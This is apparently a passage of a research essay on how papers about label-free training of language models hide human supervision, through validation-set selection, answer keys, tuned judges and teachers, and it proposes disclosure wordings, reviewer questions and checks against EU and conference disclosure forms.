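| Worst setting according to the validation labels | 69.4 |

Cross-validation repeatedly trains on some of the 32 examples and tests on the rest, so it needs no extra labels. Here it did slightly worse than choosing at random. A choice among 16 settings carries at most 4 bits of information, yet the setting chosen with validation labels scored 3.3 points higher than the average setting. Some of that gain is the inflation just described, because the same labels picked the best setting and measured its score. Still, without the validation labels, ADAPET fell behind two earlier methods that it had beaten with them.

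Choosing well also takes far more labels than the few bits suggest. A preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues indicated that reliably choosing better-than-average settings requires several thousand examples. When they used five examples to choose a prompt, it scored 5–7 points below the best one, and using 40 didn't clearly help. They therefore recommend counting every validation example among the examples a method uses. They also noted that the developers of CLIP, a model for images and text, had tuned its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images before reporting how well it did with no examples.

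Several studies of unsupervised translation also trained without parallel data but used it for tuning, as Jalota, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) note in *Translating away Translationese without Parallel Data*. Artetxe and colleagues had advised developing on a different language pair. Jalota and colleagues designed their own method to rewrite translated text so that it reads like original writing, without needing parallel data. Instead of tuning on such data, they chose models by how well the output kept the meaning of the input and how predictable its words were. But they set one threshold partly by inspecting the sentence pairs it accepted, which is a small amount of direct supervision.

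Recent label-free papers handle selection differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues train every method for the same fixed amount on each benchmark and report the final checkpoint, because a real user wouldn't know when performance starts to decline. Of the 120 results in their main table, 19 are marked as collapsed, including 2 for their own method. Choosing the best checkpoint could have made some of these look like gains. However, they compared versions of their method by accuracy on two of the benchmarks, so the answers may have influenced its design.

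Zuo and colleagues set training length by dataset size, using 10 episodes for MATH-500, 30 for AMC and 80 for AIME 2024. Their description of the set-up gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint. They also show runs on AIME 2024 that failed with an unsuitable batch size or temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). Entropy stayed high in those runs, which a team could notice without labels.

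In FreePRM, Sun and colleagues give the last step of a solution extra weight. They compared weights on ProcessBench, their main benchmark, using a fifth of the training data. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased the score from 34.3 to 49.1, and larger weights did worse. If they used this comparison to choose the weight, the experts' step labels in ProcessBench helped shape a method that they say trains without such labels.

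### Training on the test questions

TTRL trains a separate model on each benchmark's questions and then tests it on those same questions. Wang, Wang and colleagues do this too. The training program never receives the answers, so this practice is not cheating in the usual sense. It also matches a real situation, in which someone has 500 unanswered questions and cares only about those.

Training on test questions, even without their answers, complicates comparisons. On MATH-500, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 46.7% to 83.4%, but the original model had not been trained on the test questions, so the gain combines general improvement with adaptation to those 500 problems. A model trained on a separate labelled dataset isn't a fair comparison either, because it has learned from answers but hasn't been trained on the test questions.

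Zuo and colleagues therefore also trained the same model on the same questions with the real answers. TTRL came close to that result, which shows that the real answers added little to practice on those questions. Each trained model improved substantially on the other benchmarks too. However, random rewards also produce large gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the votes may have contributed little to this transfer. Training on half of a benchmark and testing on the other half would give a cleaner estimate of the improvement on new questions of the same kind.

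### Whether an answer key is human supervision

The best argument that answer keys don't count as human supervision is that they record facts, not opinions. Any competent person would give 14 as the answer to the fraction problem, so it makes no difference who wrote the key, whereas replacing a crowdworker can change which of two replies is labeled more helpful. Lightman and colleagues had something like this in mind when they wrote that supervision by final answer needs no humans.

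The best reason to count answer keys and validation labels as human supervision is that somebody had to work out each answer. This is easy for a school problem, but only a few people, or nobody, may be able to solve a research problem. A model trained on expert answers depends on those experts even if they would all agree on the answers.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of key. Wu and colleagues trained a model on random arithmetic problems that a program could solve. People wrote the program but didn't have to judge any answers, so it would be odd to call its output human labels. Unit tests are closer to an expert's key, because someone usually has to decide what each new program should do. A proof checker applies rules that people wrote once, and can use them to check any number of proofs. But it needs a formal statement of each theorem, and it can't verify that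 the statement expresses what its author meant.

| Source of correctness | What people supply once | What people supply for each new task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert answer key | Rules for matching answers | The correct answer |
| Generated arithmetic | A program that writes and solves problems | Nothing |
| Unit tests | Software that runs the tests | Usually a set of tests |
| Proof checker | The rules of proof | Usually a formal statement |

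In practice, people must write more answers as problems are added, but they can reuse a checker. If each answer costs $5, 10,000 problems cost $50,000 and a million cost $5 million. A checker that costs $50,000 to build costs the same for either number, provided that new problems come in a form it can handle. An answer key can also be reused, but only to grade any number of attempts at the same problem.

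For this reason, Yang and colleagues put answer keys at L0, their level with the most human supervision, but they apply the distinction unevenly. Their L2 includes a reward for reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable, although this reward also needs a new reference answer for every new problem. They partly concede this when they note that a separate answer for each task is still close to supervision of every example.

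A fixed checker can also correct errors that majority voting makes worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues distinguish errors that come from sampling too few answers from errors that come from a model's preference for a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority is wrong about 75% of the time with 11 samples and about 98% of the time with 101, and the votes alone give no way to detect the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check by an external tool, so a wrong answer can be rejected even when it is the most common one. If the tool is a general program such as a code interpreter, the check adds outside evidence without anyone writing an answer to each problem.

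Whether an answer key matters depends partly on why a team wants to avoid human labels. A list of correct sums poses little risk to a team worried about inheriting crowdworkers' tastes. But a team working on problems that nobody can solve has no answer key for training or for choosing a checkpoint. It may be able to use a proof checker, though not an expert's answers. A label-free method tuned on validation answers has not yet been shown to work on such problems.

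## What a claim should disclose and how a reviewer can classify it

Reviewers who disagree about whether an answer key is human supervision can still agree that a training program read one. If authors record where human judgement entered the training process, readers can decide for themselves whether "no human supervision" is a fair description. When a paper lacks this record, a reviewer can often reconstruct most of it.

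### Five questions

A reviewer can ask the same five questions about each of the seven places where human judgement can enter, from the task prompts to evaluation.

1. Whose judgement set the signal?
2. Did anyone collect it for this training?
3. Did it arrive as data or through another model?
4. Did the baseline have it too?
5. Does the result survive without it?

A reviewer can use questions 1 to 3 to classify the supervision as direct, indirect or laundered, and questions 4 and 5 to judge how much the source matters to the claim. If the authors can remove a source without losing the result, they need to mention that source only briefly.

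Suppose a paper reports that training a base model on a judge model's scores raised its accuracy in mathematics from 50% to 66% "without supervision". The judge's developer had tuned it on crowdworkers' preferences, so the reward carries laundered supervision. The baseline is the base model before this training, which had no access to the judge, so the 16-point gain may partly reflect those preferences. Nobody has repeated the training with an untuned judge, so question 5 remains unanswered. The researchers also picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the test problems, which makes the benchmark's answers indirect supervision. They can still accurately claim that they collected no labels themselves.

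For a closed judge or teacher, the answer to question 1 is often "unknown", and a reviewer should never record it as "none". If a developer publishes nothing about how it tuned a model, the model may have learned from a million human comparisons or from none. Sometimes outsiders know part of the answer. The Zephyr researchers listed GPT-4 as trained with RLHF, so a reviewer should record Zephyr's preferences as "laundered, amount unknown". The answer can also be unknown for a model with open weights. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but its developers haven't explained how they trained the critic model that checked its example answers.

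### Wordings that authors can defend

Authors can choose from at least three wordings that are more specific than "no human supervision".

| Wording | What it commits the authors to | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| "No new human labels" | Nobody labelled, compared or wrote examples for this training | Answer keys, labelled validation sets, tuned judges and teachers |
| "No human labels read during training or selection" | No label, old or new, affected a reward, a filter, a setting or the choice of checkpoint | Tuned models, written principles, labels that only grade the finished model |
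| "No preference-tuned or instruction-tuned model in the pipeline" | Every model that starts the training, writes data, judges or filters is a base model | Answer keys and other labels, and pretraining text that tuned models wrote or selected |

A claim that a method reads no labels during training or selection is stricter than a claim that it uses no new labels, because a method that reads no labels cannot use new ones. A claim that training involves no tuned model is independent of both. When Rentschler and Roberts showed a base-model evaluator the true answer for 1% of prompts, their training involved no tuned model, but it did read labels. Majority voting that starts from a chatbot and stops after a fixed number of steps reads no labels, but the chatbot is a tuned model.

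People who count only new human work would accept "no new human labels" as grounds for saying "no human supervision", at least if their concern is cost. If they care about problems that nobody can solve, they need the stricter wording about reading labels, because nobody could supply the answers needed to choose a checkpoint. Yang and colleagues would also want more than "no new human labels" from a method that uses an answer key, since their ladder puts answer keys at L0.

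People who want every human source named could accept any of the three wordings as accurate, but would still want the list of sources. Someone worried about secondhand preferences would look for the wording about tuned models, and would also want the base model named, because developers use the word "base" loosely.

Lack of space is rarely a good reason to make a vague claim. "No new human labels; training starts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and we chose the checkpoint on 500 labelled problems" takes 17 words and would fit in most abstracts.

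### Six methods classified

The table applies the questions to six methods from earlier sections. The third column gives the strongest wording that the published descriptions support.

| Method | Main route | Strongest supported wording | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| uPRM, the unsupervised process reward model | Laundered, with some indirect | No new human labels | An instruction-tuned model computes the training score, and benchmark answers helped the researchers choose how to score a whole solution. |
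| Internal Coherence Maximization, Llama experiments | Indirect | No new human labels, and no tuned model assigns the labels | A base model assigns the labels, but people wrote the task descriptions and consistency rules, and on TruthfulQA the rule came from the answer key. |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | Laundered | No new human labels | Instruction-tuned models wrote the answer pairs and judged them. |
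| Math-Shepherd | Indirect | No new human labels in the training data | The program can't compute a step label without the stored final answer. The researchers marked 160 steps by hand, but only to check the labels. |
| Cross-Model Entropy | Laundered, amount unknown | No new human labels | The reward is the probability that an instruction-tuned Gemma model gives to a response, and it is unclear which Gemma model the researchers used. |
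| TTRL | Depends on the starting model | No human labels read during training | Majority votes replace the answer key. The wording could include selection if the researchers confirmed that no answers guided their settings or checkpoints. |

"No new human labels" fits all six methods, so readers also need to know how human supervision enters each one. Math-Shepherd needs a correct answer for every problem. Cross-Model Entropy needs no correct answers, but it depends on a tuned model's learned preferences in a way that Math-Shepherd's reward doesn't.

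Each row describes particular experiments, and replacing one model can change the classification. For example, using a base model as the verifier in Cross-Model Entropy would remove its main source of laundered supervision. Starting TTRL from a chatbot would introduce a source of laundered supervision.

### Where careful reviewers would still disagree

Roy and colleagues' TTRL run on the base model Qwen2.5-7B almost matched training with an answer key. Suppose a team repeats that run but fixes the training length in advance, so that no label affects the reward, the settings or the checkpoint.

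One reviewer accepts that the training used no labels and no tuned model. She lets the claim of "no human supervision" stand because the only human contribution left is the problems and the pretraining text, and she sees no reason to count either. Her colleague points out that tuned models helped write and select some of that text. He considers this laundered supervision from one stage earlier.

The two reviewers agree on every fact but differ on whether text still counts as ordinary pretraining text after a tuned model has written or selected it. The definitions in the first section support both views, because they exempt ordinary pretraining text but include judgement that arrives through a model's outputs. The disagreement would hardly matter if an experiment showed that the selected text contributes almost nothing, but if the contribution were large, the reviewers would still have to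 decide what to call it. The team can avoid the problem by naming Qwen2.5-7B and claiming only that no labels entered the reward or the selection.

### A checklist from vision research

Lao proposes a six-item checklist for papers on label-free learning from images. The right-hand column below adapts it to language models and is not part of his proposal.

| Item | What Lao asks authors to state | Adaptation for language models |
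|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dependence | Whether the method uses pretraining, which models, and roughly how much computing they took | Name the starting model and every judge, teacher and filter, and mark each as base, instruction-tuned, preference-tuned or unknown |
| Frozen or adaptive reliance | Whether the pretrained parts stay fixed or change during training, and which layers change | Say whether the judge stays fixed or changes along with the model in training |
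| Scope of pretraining data | Size and type of data, public or private, and overlap with the final task | Report known overlap with the benchmarks, and any known instruction data or model-written text |
| Data distribution | Sources, filtering rules, and biases such as centred objects | Say who or what wrote and selected the prompts and solutions |
| Learning invariances | Alterations applied to the images, what the model learns to ignore, and known failures | State the assumption behind the reward, such as that the most common answer is usually right, and when training collapsed |
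| Leakage risks | Whether anyone tuned settings or pretrained representations on the evaluation data | List the labels that guided settings, prompts and checkpoints |

The first item changes the most. The name of a vision model such as DINOv2 usually identifies its training method, but language models often come in a base version and a tuned version with nearly the same name. Language models also need a seventh item for written instructions, since a judge's prompt or a list of principles can set the standard for every reward. Authors can publish the full text of these instructions.

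Lao doesn't want the checklist to become a condition for publication. He compares it with the short statements about computing resources that many papers already include, and he warns that it doesn't cover every assumption.

### What existing forms require

The EU's AI Act requires developers who place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the most detailed official disclosure form. It covers every stage from pretraining to alignment, and three of its requirements concern inherited supervision.

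- A developer who has modified a general-purpose model already on the EU market must name it. The developer then describes only the data used for the modification and links to the original model's summary if there is one.
- A developer who trains directly on another model's outputs, including through distillation or AI feedback, must name that model if it is on the market. For other models, including the developer's own unreleased ones, the summary must give some information. This includes a general description of their training data, if the developer knows it and people need it to exercise their legal rights.
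- Human labels that the developer commissioned, and human data for reinforcement learning, go under "other sources of data" with a short description.

The template's section on synthetic data excludes models that only clean or enrich data, so the reward models that filtered Qwen2.5's pretraining text would probably need no entry there. Developers also don't have to publish the exact mix of their sources. A reader therefore can't use the template to measure the influence of human preferences. The European Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders, people whose personal data developers have used, and competitors.

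In the form it completed in August 2026 to summarize training data for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models, NVIDIA lists dozens of outside models that generated some of that data, including Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model used in uPRM. It also lists eleven unreleased teachers of its own, for subjects such as chat, coding and search. NVIDIA reports, presumably correctly, that its main Nemotron 3 models are not modifications of any earlier general-purpose model, so a reviewer who asked only about the starting model would miss all of these teachers.

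Even the list of teachers is incomplete. It omits ChatGPT, although the public datasets in the same summary include WildChat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. This is because the template puts model-written text from a public dataset in the section on public datasets. Human annotation is also easy to miss, because NVIDIA mentions it under private datasets from outside suppliers rather than under other sources.

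Many developers have published late or published little. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries in early December 2026 and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticizes unclear language about synthetic data, even though the template has specific fields for it. The EU's AI Office sent formal requests in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

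Research papers fall under conference rules instead. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics. Authors should also describe any language model that is an "important, original, or non-standard" part of their method. A judge that supplies the reward clearly qualifies. However, authors can follow this rule by describing how they used the model, without reporting how its developer trained it. They can also follow the reproducibility guidance without reporting this, since another team can rerun a method from downloaded weights without knowing whose preferences shaped them.

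The main conferences on language processing share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which has its own checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* explains that the checklist covers how authors collected and annotated data, which datasets they used, and how they trained and evaluated their models. Organisers now publish the answers with each accepted paper and can reject a paper without review if the answers are misleading. But authors who annotated nothing could answer the annotation questions truthfully without mentioning that their judge model had learned from a million human comparisons.

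Conferences could close much of this gap by adding one question about which models supplied initial weights, scores or training text, and what human labels those models' developers report using.

### What a reviewer can ask authors to test

Disclosure can tell readers that a source of supervision was present, but measuring how much it contributed requires an experiment. In the hypothetical case of the judge that raised accuracy from 50% to 66%, a reviewer might ask for three more results.

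| Run | Accuracy (%) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, original prompt | 50 | |
| Untrained model, prompt with worked examples | 56 | 6 |
| Training with random rewards | 59 | 3 |
| Training with the judge's base version | 64 | 5 |
| Training with the tuned judge | 66 | 2 |

Of the reported 16-point gain, six points come from a better prompt and three from training on rewards that carry no information. Another five require a judge, but not a tuned one. The remaining two may depend on the judge's tuning.

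Even those two points are uncertain. If the test has 500 questions and the two runs make independent errors, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 500 + 0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.030,

or 3 points, so the tuning may have contributed nothing. Reducing this to 1 point would take about 4,500 questions. Comparing the runs question by question can help, because both face the same test. Neither approach accounts for differences between random seeds, which were very large in some of the random-reward experiments on OLMo 2, so each row really needs several runs.

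The base version of a judge may also do worse for mundane reasons, such as failing to answer in the requested format. The gap between the two judges therefore measures the effect of all the tuning, including any improvement in following instructions. If the developer has released a version with instruction tuning but no preference tuning, running it can help separate the effects of the two kinds of tuning.

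If a paper compares its method with another trained model, a reviewer should check that the other model is a matched baseline. For a method like Zephyr, that baseline would be a model trained by simple imitation of the same teacher. uPRM already has a matched baseline, so the most useful extra run would replace Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with its base version.

Testing on a second model family guards against results that depend on one developer's data, as TTRL's often seem to depend on Qwen's. In vision, Lao similarly asks authors to try several kinds of pretrained model and to acknowledge it if their method works with only one. The second family should be as unrelated to the first as possible. Nemotron would be a poor choice alongside Qwen, because NVIDIA trained it partly on text from more than twenty Qwen models. A fully documented family such as OLMo is better, because a reviewer can check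 its training data for text from Qwen models.

Few authors can run all of these tests, so a reviewer should start with the test for the source of supervision that most resembles what the paper claims to have avoided. If the claim is about human preferences, the reviewer should first ask the authors to replace the tuned judge. If the authors credit majority votes with teaching a model mathematics, the first test should be random rewards. If they claim to need no labels at all, the most useful request may take no extra work, because they can report the final checkpoint of a run whose length they fixed in advance.

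### Tracing a model's ancestry

When authors don't know or don't report where a model came from, an investigator can sometimes find out from the model itself. This is easiest if one model is a fine-tuned copy of another and both sets of weights are public. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the copy's weights stay much closer to the original's than to those of any independently trained model.

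Weights are much less useful for identifying a teacher, because a student that learns from a teacher's text starts from its own weights and may have a different architecture. The investigator has to look for shared habits in the outputs, such as the stock phrases about personal experience that an early version of Zephyr had picked up.

Such tests produce many false alarms when there are many possible teachers. Suppose a test detects 90% of true teachers and wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models (invented figures). An investigator checks one student against 40 candidates, one of which was its teacher. On average, the test will flag 0.9 true teachers and 39 × 0.05 = 1.95 unrelated models, so only about a third of the flags will be right. The chance of at least one false accusation is 1 − 0.95³⁹, or 86%. Reducing that chance to about 4% would require a test that wrongly flags only one unrelated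 model in a thousand.

Shared habits also have innocent explanations. Two students of the same teacher will resemble each other although neither taught the other. A model can pick up ChatGPT's phrases from web pages or from a public dataset like WildChat-1M, even if its developer never used ChatGPT as a teacher. The model still inherits the habits, but not by the route an investigator might allege.

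A negative result is weak evidence as well. The invented test misses one teacher in ten, and nobody can run it on a teacher they have never heard of, such as NVIDIA's unreleased teachers before the company published their names. A positive result is a good reason to question the authors, but a reviewer shouldn't change "unknown" to "none" because of a negative one.

### What disclosure costs

Completing a form takes little time if authors only have to describe their own work. The EU template is a sensible example to follow, because a developer who modifies someone else's model can link to the original summary. The NeurIPS checklist doesn't count towards the nine-page limit.

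Long disclosure forms are harder to justify for a research paper. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) needed 242 measures to grade the EU summaries, including 28 for synthetic and other data. Small teams have still managed disclosure on that scale. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), by the same researchers, reports that four of the first five summaries passed, mostly those from open-source developers, and argues that well-funded laboratories could do the same. The AI Accountability Lab's later grades support this argument. Its best marks went to small or public projects such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got a D+ for usefulness.

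Those grades also show that a completed form can be long and still disclose little. Asking for a model's exact name leaves less room for evasion than asking for a general description.

Running an experiment costs more than filling in a form. Training uPRM took 5.5 hours on eight chips, or 44 chip-hours. Five runs with a base version of the same model would take about 220 chip-hours, or $660 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, which most research groups can afford. Requesting the same runs for a model hundreds of times larger would be unreasonable, so in that case the authors might run the test on a small version and say so.

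Authors can't always find out how their starting model was trained. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found a training-data summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December its tracker also included DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance, but not Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the starting point for much of the research on label-free training. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027. Even diligent authors who build on Qwen2.5 may therefore have to write "unknown" in several places.

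Reviewers shouldn't punish an answer of "unknown", which would tempt authors to guess, or ignore it, which would give them no reason to look. A fair rule is that "unknown" rules out only the wordings that depend on the missing fact. For example, a team that doesn't know how its closed judge was trained can still claim "no new human labels", but not "no preference-tuned model in the pipeline".

That rule favours groups with their own base models. Anthropic could run Internal Coherence Maximization on a pretrained Claude model that nobody outside the company can download, whereas the only models available to a university group that are good enough for its task may be tuned ones. Giving extra credit for weaker assumptions, as Lao proposes, could make the stronger wordings a reward for owning the model with the least human supervision in its training.

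Open base models reduce this advantage. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) describes the 17 trillion tokens used to train its Apertus 1.5 model as fully transparent and reproducible. Outsiders can check such data for instruction examples and model-written text, but they can't inspect Claude's training data.

Reviewers can ask how well the evidence supports the wording, rather than how impressive the wording is. If a small group claims only "no new human labels", names its tuned judge and reports a matched baseline, readers can check the claim. If a laboratory reports "no tuned model" for a closed base model, it may well be right, but readers have to trust the laboratory.
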